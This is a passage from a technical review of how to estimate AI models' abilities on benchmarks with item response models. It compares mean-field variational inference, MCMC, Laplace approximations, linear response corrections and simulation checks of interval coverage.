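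They also tried a version in which the network did not see the item parameters, so that ability and difficulty were independent in the approximation. Its estimates correlated below 0.1 with the true values, compared with more than 0.9 for the standard version. But when they dropped the network and fitted a separate posterior for each person, still independent of the items, ability estimates were even better than those from standard VIBO. The network version's poor result is therefore not strong evidence against factorization.

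The failure therefore came from combining independence with a shared network. The simulated data may have made it worse. Wu and colleagues drew discriminations from a normal distribution with mean zero, so on about half the items, people with higher ability were less likely to answer correctly. A network that treats all items alike could learn almost nothing about ability from such answers.

Wu and colleagues tested uncertainty less rigorously than they tested estimates. They used each method to generate new answers, then compared the average number of right answers per person and per item. HMC and VIBO agreed closely on five real data sets, but two posteriors with very different widths can give the same averages. The only systematic disagreement was on data from the language app Duolingo, with 2,587 learners and 2,125 words. This data set had the fewest people per item, and AI benchmarks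 usually have even fewer models per item.

### AI benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues ran the largest test aimed at AI evaluation. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, simulated response matrices under three item response models, and compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural estimator. Across 18,000 conditions, they examined how much computation each method needed and how reliably it recovered rankings, predicted performance and item characteristics.

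Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or abilities were not normally distributed. Jiang and colleagues note that the distribution of AI models' abilities may be skewed, clustered or multi-peaked.

Neither condition points to factorization in particular. With few models, any method has little information about each item. At best, when every model has a 50% chance of solving an item, the standard error of the item's difficulty is 2 divided by the square root of the number of models, which is 0.34 logits for 35 models and 0.58 for 12.

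When abilities are not normally distributed, a normal prior distorts the estimates. Suppose half the models have abilities near -1.5 and half near 1.5, and each model's own results have a standard error of 0.5. A normal prior with the same variance as the abilities shrinks every estimate by 10%, which moves both groups about 0.15 logits towards zero, where there are no models. MCMC with the same prior would make the same error.

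Evaluators may have no classical alternative to variational methods on a large benchmark. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fitted 2PL models to data from 2,211 AI models on six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, each with between 541 and 12,032 items. The standard maximum-likelihood package, mirt, failed to converge on the four largest benchmarks.

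Qu and colleagues also tested *py-irt*, a Python library that fits Bayesian item response models to large data sets by variational inference. They compared it with mirt, two general-purpose optimisers and their own method in simulations that varied the noise, the missing data and the share of items with no discrimination. They found py-irt substantially less accurate than the other methods, so they left it out of their study of real benchmarks. On the real data, their own method ran 41 to 86 times faster than the next fastest.

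This is a reason to be careful with py-irt's estimates, but it does not show that the mean-field approximation is the cause. The test compared point estimates, and factorization often has little effect on those. Py-irt follows noisy gradients computed from small batches of results, so it can stop too early or use a poor step size.

Priors can also change estimates substantially. Suppose 140 models of ability 0 attempt an item and only one solves it. Maximum likelihood puts the item's difficulty at 4.9 logits. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable difficulty is 3.4, even when computed exactly. Methods without priors will look more accurate in a simulation with many such items. To find the cause, Qu and colleagues would have had to run py-irt for longer and fit the same model and priors by MCMC.

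Variational estimates of item difficulty can be very stable when there are enough AI models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used stochastic variational inference to fit 1,000 open-weight models on all 14,042 MMLU questions. Separate fits to two random halves of the models gave difficulties that correlated at 0.992. If error variance is inversely proportional to the number of models, the correlation would be about 0.90 for two groups of 35 similar models and about 0.75 for two groups of 12.

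These figures measure repeatability, so an error that affects both halves equally would not lower them. Both halves also contained closely related models, since the 1,000 models cover just 50 combinations of base family and size. Difficulties estimated from unrelated families would probably agree less well.

### Has anyone measured coverage on AI benchmarks?

None of these studies measured how often mean-field intervals contain the true ability on AI benchmark data. Jiang and colleagues assessed rankings, predictions and item characteristics, and Qu and colleagues the accuracy of estimates. Ge and colleagues used variational inference to fit their model of coding agents and judged the fit by how well it predicted success. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues compared their neural estimator with variational inference and MCMC on 12 language models and 11 benchmarks, but they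 compared only point estimates and the reliability of rankings.

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) came closest, by adding intervals to Zhou and colleagues' estimator. It uses a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the most probable values, based on the curvature of the posterior there. It computes the uncertainty about abilities as if the item parameters were known, and the uncertainty about items as if the abilities were known. Like a mean-field approximation, it therefore ignores the posterior dependence between abilities and item parameters.

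Mandujano Reyes tested the intervals on held-out answers by comparing predicted probabilities of success with actual success rates. For abilities, the average gap was 5 to 7 percentage points, which Mandujano Reyes considers good calibration. But only 2 of the 66 pairs of models were distinguishable, even with data on 29,309 items.

That is hard to believe, because the three weakest models were each at least 5.1 units of ability below each of the three strongest, yet at least seven of those nine pairs counted as indistinguishable. For this to happen, the standard deviation of the gap must be above 3, but with 20,000 answers per model, the standard error of a difference in plain accuracy is at most half a percentage point. The intervals are probably far too wide, and the check on held-out answers did not reveal this. A similar check could just as easily miss intervals that are too narrow.

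The case against mean-field error bars on AI leaderboards therefore rests on theory and on tests with similar kinds of data. It is strongest for the overall level mu, where the algebra, Menictas and colleagues' simulations and the UQF results all agree. For a single AI model's level, figures such as 86% coverage come from calculations for an idealised table, and nobody has checked them against the software that evaluators use. Jiang and colleagues' simulation design would allow this check, which only requires recording each tool's intervals and counting how many contain the known true ability.

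## Which methods give more trustworthy intervals, and how can they be checked?

An analyst can avoid variational inference altogether and still leave the item-sampling variance out of the error bars. A common shortcut is to estimate the difficulties first, then treat them as known when computing abilities. The variance of an ability is then

1 / (sum of p × (1 - p) + 1/t2_theta)

where p is the model's fitted chance of success on each item it attempted. With continuous scores, each item contributes 1/s2 instead of p × (1 - p), so the variance is 1/(J/s2 + 1/t2_theta). This is exactly the mean-field variance of theta_i. In the complete table of 20 models and 200 items it gives a standard deviation of 0.156, while the exact figure for a model's level is 0.211. The "95%" interval covers the level about 85% of the time.

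Bulut computes the standard errors for coding agents this way, from each run's results and the fitted task difficulties. The median standard error of 0.14 logits therefore applies to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If task difficulties had a variance of 4, as in the earlier examples, the standard error for other tasks of the same kind would be about 0.17.

Testing more models gives more precise estimates of the tested items' difficulties, but it does not reduce the item-sampling variance. In simulations, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that the uncertainty of item parameters falls as one over the square root of the number of models.

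For the gap between two models on a complete matrix, the shortcut is harmless with continuous scores, because the difficulties cancel.

### MCMC, and samplers built for crossed effects

MCMC includes all of this uncertainty if it runs long enough. The simplest version is the Gibbs sampler. It draws mu from its distribution given the current abilities and difficulties, then draws the abilities given everything else, then the difficulties, then the variances, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. The spread of the draws of mu + theta_i measures the uncertainty about model i's level.

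Successive draws are correlated, for the same reason that coordinate ascent is slow. In the table of 20 models and 200 items, with the variances known, the sampler needs about 80 cycles to produce the equivalent of one independent draw of the average ability. With 2,000 items it needs about 800. Sampling is still practical on the smaller table, where the equivalent of 1,000 independent draws takes 80,000 cycles over only 4,000 results.

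*Scalable inference for crossed random effects models* (2018) fixes the problem with a small change to the code. Its collapsed Gibbs sampler draws mu together with the abilities, then again together with the difficulties. On a complete table with normal noise and known variances, every cycle gives an independent draw.

When answers are scored right or wrong, a sampler cannot draw mu and the abilities together from a formula. The sampler in *Scalable Bayesian computation for crossed and nested hierarchical models* (Papaspiliopoulos, Stumpf-Fetizon and Zanella, 2021) works with the levels mu + theta_i instead. It draws mu given the current levels, then proposes a new value for each level and accepts or rejects it. It then does the same for the items. The computation per cycle is proportional to the number of results plus the number of unknowns. In simulations with 90% of the cells empty, the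 number of cycles per independent draw did not grow with the size of the table, and switching from continuous to right-or-wrong scores at most roughly doubled that number. *Linear-cost unbiased posterior estimates for crossed effects and matrix factorization models* (2024) builds on this sampler.

Poorly connected tables slow the collapsed sampler down but do not bias it. On a table where two groups of models shared no items, the partially factorized approximation understated the variance by a factor of 12.5 in the worst case, while the collapsed sampler would need only about 12 cycles per independent draw.

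Variational inference is not always faster than sampling. Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues fitted a model with 210 unknown effects to a Spanish election survey of 9,234 respondents. In the same computing time, their sampler estimated the posterior means and standard deviations more accurately than ADVI, Stan's variational routine.

MCMC is already practical for AI benchmarks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used it to fit a 1PL model to each of 25 benchmarks, mostly with 12 language models and up to 32 attempts per item. All 25 fits passed three checks on the draws. R-hat compares the spread between separately started runs with the spread within each run, and should be close to 1. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. Divergent transitions are steps where the sampler failed to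 follow the shape of the posterior.

These checks test the sampler, not the statistical model. Suppose the interaction between AI models and items has a variance of 1, as in the Terminal-Bench example, and a Rasch fit treats 32 attempts at each item as independent. Its "95%" intervals for the gap between two AI models then contain the true gap only about 53% of the time, however long the sampler runs. With few AI models, the result also depends on the prior for t2_theta.

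### A Laplace approximation with the joint covariance

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution around its peak. For given variances, the software finds the most probable mu, abilities and difficulties, and measures how sharply the log posterior bends there in every direction. These curvatures form a matrix with one row for each unknown. The software uses them to approximate the probability of the data, and adjusts the variances to make that probability as high as possible. Inverting the final matrix gives the joint covariance of all the unknowns, and for a model's level

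variance of mu + theta_i = variance of mu + variance of theta_i + 2 × covariance of mu and theta_i

This is exact when the noise is normal and the variances are known. The matrix has to include mu as well as the difficulties. Inverting it with mu held fixed gives 0.195 instead of 0.211 for the level in the 20-by-200 table.

Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues prove that the computation needed for such matrix methods grows faster than the data when a crossed table gains both rows and columns. AI benchmarks usually have few rows, so the calculation is fast. No two difficulties share a nonzero entry in the curvature matrix, so the software can eliminate the items one at a time. For the MMLU-Pro matrix of 48 models and 12,257 items, this takes about 28 million multiplications and leaves a matrix with 49 rows. Bulut used the R package lme4, which relies on a Laplace approximation, to fit the Terminal-Bench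 data in a few seconds and the SWE-bench data in a few minutes.

Takeishi and Sugasawa (2025), in *Scalable Estimation of Crossed Random Effects Models via Multi-way Discretization*, warn that the Laplace approximation can be poor for crossed data that are not normal. For individual abilities, the error is often small. If a model solved all 12 of its items, each of difficulty 0, and its ability has a standard normal prior, the Laplace approximation gives an ability estimate of 1.76 with a standard deviation of 0.63, while the exact posterior has mean 1.84 and standard deviation 0.64. The estimated variances are more prone to error, especially when each item has only a few answers.

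The intervals also treat the estimated variances as exact. A parametric bootstrap shows how uncertain those estimates are, as it did for Bulut's variance shares.

### Partial factorization in practice

The R package vglmer, from Goplerud and colleagues, fits the partially factorized approximation and lets the analyst choose which effects may depend on everything else. Each cycle first updates the variances and the weights of the answers. It then updates the chosen effects given the other effects, and finally updates each remaining group of effects with the chosen ones integrated out.

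The computation needed for each cycle grows with the cube of the number of effects in the dependent group, but only in proportion to the number outside it. Including mu and the subject effects in the dependent group, as Goplerud and colleagues advise for nested items, therefore usually adds little computation.

When a benchmark has only a few dozen models, the dependent group can also include their abilities. This leaves only the difficulties outside the group, so the result is exact for any pattern of missing cells if the noise is normal and the variances are known. For two models that each attempted 100 items, with none in common, including the abilities raises the standard deviation of the gap from 0.31, the value with mu alone, to the correct 0.41.

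The fit still treats the variances as independent of the other unknowns, and with right-or-wrong scores it still treats very easy and very hard items as more informative than they are. Pathfinder, another variational routine in Stan, keeps some of the correlations. Like ADVI, it did better than partial factorization on small right-or-wrong tables and worse on large ones.

### Correcting a mean-field fit with linear response

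An analyst who already has a mean-field fit can correct many of its variances without refitting by using the linear response method of Giordano and colleagues. The method relies on a general fact about probability distributions. Adding tz to the log posterior, where z is one of the unknowns and t is a small number, tilts the posterior towards larger values of z. As t increases from zero, the mean of each unknown initially changes at a rate equal to its covariance with z.

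Mean-field often gets the means right, so its means should also move at about the right rate. Write V for the mean-field covariance matrix and H for the second derivatives of the average log posterior with respect to the means. The corrected covariance is

(Id - V × H)^(-1) × V

where Id is the identity matrix. Take two unknowns with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Mean-field gives each a variance of 0.19 and no covariance, so V has 0.19 on its diagonal. H has 0.9/0.19 off its diagonal and zeros on it. The formula returns variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.9.

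The correction is exact for any normal posterior, so it restores the figure of 0.211 for a model's level in the table of 20 models and 200 items. It can also correct the weights of very easy and very hard items. In the earlier case of a model attempting 100 items of the same known difficulty at a logit of 3, the variational fit gave a standard error of 0.26 instead of 0.47. Tilting the posterior moves the estimated ability, which changes the weights of the answers, and accounting for this change brings the standard error back to about 0.47.

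The formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each unknown. If the analyst needs intervals only for the abilities, and the part of the matrix for the other unknowns is easy to invert, as it is for item difficulties, then inverting a smaller matrix is enough. The analyst must first run the mean-field fit to convergence, because the formula assumes that the means have settled.

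Giordano and colleagues ran 198 simulations of data from two overlapping clusters, with 10,000 points each. The corrected standard deviations closely matched those from MCMC and took far less time to compute. The correction worked less well where mean-field got the means wrong. In their random-effects simulations, it improved the standard deviation for the parameter that controls the spread of the effects, but did not make it accurate.

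With few models, linear response also fails to account for the uncertainty about t2_theta. In the earlier case of five models whose levels are known exactly, a small tilt moves the estimate of mu but leaves the compromise value of t2_theta unchanged, so the corrected interval is the same as the mean-field one and still covers the true value 88% of the time.

### Composite likelihood

Xu, Reid and Kong (2023), in *Gaussian variational approximation with composite likelihood for crossed random effect models*, avoid the crossed structure by adding the logarithms of two likelihoods, one that ignores the column effects and one that ignores the row effects. Each row and each column then needs only its own one-dimensional integral, which they handle with a normal variational approximation. Ignoring one set of effects shifts the intercept by a known amount, which they correct afterwards. They calculate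 standard errors with a separate large-sample formula.

For a 100-by-100 table of counts, this took 0.63 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for a variational fit to the full likelihood. The standard errors were somewhat too small, particularly on smaller tables. For 50-by-50 tables, the intercept estimates had a standard deviation of 0.14 across simulations, but the formula gave an average standard error of 0.11. For estimates of the spread of the random effects, the figures were 0.09 and 0.05.

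The method covers counts and positive amounts in tables with no missing entries. An evaluator could use it for the number of errors in a program or the cost of a run, but not for right-or-wrong answers. In a logistic model, ignoring differences in item difficulty compresses the whole scale and shifts the intercept. If item difficulties have a variance of 4, a 1-logit gap between two models shrinks to about 0.65 logits. The method's standard errors also apply only to the overall parameters, not to individual abilities.

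### Simulate, refit and count

Any of these methods can fail on a particular benchmark, so the analyst should test the intervals on simulated data of the same shape:

1. Fit the model and keep the estimates of mu, t2_theta, t2_b and, for continuous scores, s2.
2. Draw new abilities and new difficulties from their populations.
3. Generate results for the same cells that are filled in the real matrix.
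4. Refit with the same software and settings, and record the intervals for levels and gaps.
5. Repeat, and count how often each kind of interval contains the true value.

In the mean-field fit to the 20-by-200 table, the 95% interval for a model's level extends 1.96 × 0.160 = 0.314 on either side of the estimate. The true standard deviation is 0.211, so the interval extends 0.314/0.211 = 1.49 true standard deviations each way. A normal distribution has 86% of its probability within 1.49 standard deviations of its mean, so the interval should cover the true level 86% of the time.

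Step 2 has to redraw the difficulties, or the simulation will miss the problem. If every simulated table uses the fitted difficulties, the items are never harder or easier than average by chance. The level estimates then vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.158, and the mean-field intervals appear to cover 95%. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) keeps the fitted values, rescales the new estimates to the mean and standard deviation of the old ones, and reports correlations and average errors. This is a reasonable test of whether the estimates can be recovered, but it doesn't measure coverage for new items.

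One hundred simulated tables are enough to distinguish 86% coverage from 95%, since the standard error of the measured coverage is at most about 3.5 percentage points. The 20 models in a table are not 20 independent tests of the level intervals, because an unusually hard set of items lowers all their estimates.

### Checks that use the real results

Simulating data from the fitted Rasch model cannot show whether that model is wrong. Comparing the fast method with MCMC on a subset of the real data cannot show this either, but it shows whether the approximation is adequate for those data. The subset should include all the AI models and a random selection of items. For an AI model's level, mean-field understates the variance by about the same factor with 200 items as with 2,000, so a subset gives a good idea of the error on the full benchmark. A subset is not a good guide to the error for mu,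 because the factor rises from 57 with 200 items to 417 with 2,000.

Resampling items relies less on the statistical model. The analyst draws as many items as the benchmark has, with replacement, keeps each item's whole column of results, refits, and repeats this a few hundred times. The spread of a model's level across the refits includes the item-sampling variance and any interaction between models and items. In the 20-by-200 example, this spread would be about 0.21. Resampling only the models would miss the item-sampling variance, because every refit would use the same items. For mu, which describes a population of models on a population of items, the analyst should resample both. If the claim extends to new subjects or new model families, the analyst should resample whole subjects or families.

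In a test on held-out runs, Bulut's intervals covered 94% of new combinations of model and scaffold but only 58% of repeat submissions, a failure that no simulation from the fitted model would have shown. The held-out runs used the same 500 tasks as the others, so this test could not detect whether the intervals omitted item-sampling variance. Detecting that requires holding out whole items and comparing each model's predicted average on them with its actual average. The predictions for all the models will tend to miss in the same direction, so one split is weak evidence.

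### Recalibrating the intervals

If the simulations show that intervals are too narrow, they also show how much to widen them. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, draw parameters from the prior, simulate a dataset from each draw and fit the approximate method to it. For each dataset they compute

z = (true value - approximate posterior mean) / approximate posterior standard deviation

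If the approximate standard deviations are right, z has a standard deviation of 1 across the datasets. If it is 1.5 instead, the interval for the real data is made 1.5 times as wide. The factor can also be chosen so that 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. The two methods gave similar factors.

One test used ADVI to estimate the average effect across eight schools. According to the simulations, the intervals needed to be about 2.4 times as wide. A factor of about 2 would have matched the width of the MCMC posterior, but the centres of the ADVI posteriors were also off by varying amounts, and the extra width made up for that.

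Each reported quantity needs its own widening factor. In the 20-by-200 table, mean-field intervals need widening by a factor of 1.32 for a model's level and about 7.5 for mu, while the intervals for gaps are already right. Multiplying every error bar by 1.32 would make the gaps look too uncertain. Finding the factors requires one refit per simulated dataset, but the refits can run in parallel and the factors can be reused for other data of the same shape.

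Priors are often broad, so many datasets simulated from them may look nothing like the real one. Cai and colleagues show that simulating from the posterior instead can make a correct answer wrong. In their example, the exact posterior has mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.71. Recalibrating it with draws from itself changes these to 0.75 and 0.61, which shifts the estimate and understates its uncertainty.

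They expect hierarchical models to do better. If the data determine mu and the variances precisely, drawing new abilities and difficulties from the fitted populations is nearly the same as drawing from the right prior. The five-step procedure above draws them from the fitted populations. With five models, t2_theta is too uncertain to hold fixed, so the simulations should cover a range of values. *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024) describes a related method that corrects variances as well as intervals, and applies it to an employment survey.

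### Choosing a method

The first thing to settle is what the evaluation will report, because a method that is adequate for gaps may be wrong for levels.

| Reported quantity | Complete matrix | Incomplete matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Order by percentage; take the uncertainty from joint draws of all abilities | Order by ability; take the uncertainty from joint draws of all abilities and difficulties |
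| Gap between two models | Joint covariance of the abilities; with continuous scores, treating difficulties as known is enough | Joint covariance of abilities and difficulties |
| Level of one model | Joint covariance including mu and the difficulties, or resampled items | Joint covariance including mu and the difficulties, checked by simulation with the same empty cells |

Ranks need joint draws because errors shared by two models cancel in the gap between them, whereas combining separate error bars counts those errors twice. If one model leads another by 0.3 logits in the 20-by-200 table, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.221, so the probability that the leader has the higher ability is about 91%. Treating the two ability estimates as independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.211, lowers that probability to 84%.

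How to compute the joint covariance then depends on the number of models. With a handful, MCMC is practical and is the only one of these methods that fully includes the uncertainty about t2_theta. The analyst should try more than one prior for t2_theta. With a few dozen to a few hundred models, a Laplace fit with the full joint covariance is usually fast enough, and a single MCMC run can confirm it. With thousands of models and thousands of items, the practical choices are a sampler built for crossed effects or partial factorization. Partial factorization requires a well-connected matrix and, for right-or-wrong answers, a correction for the easy and hard items.
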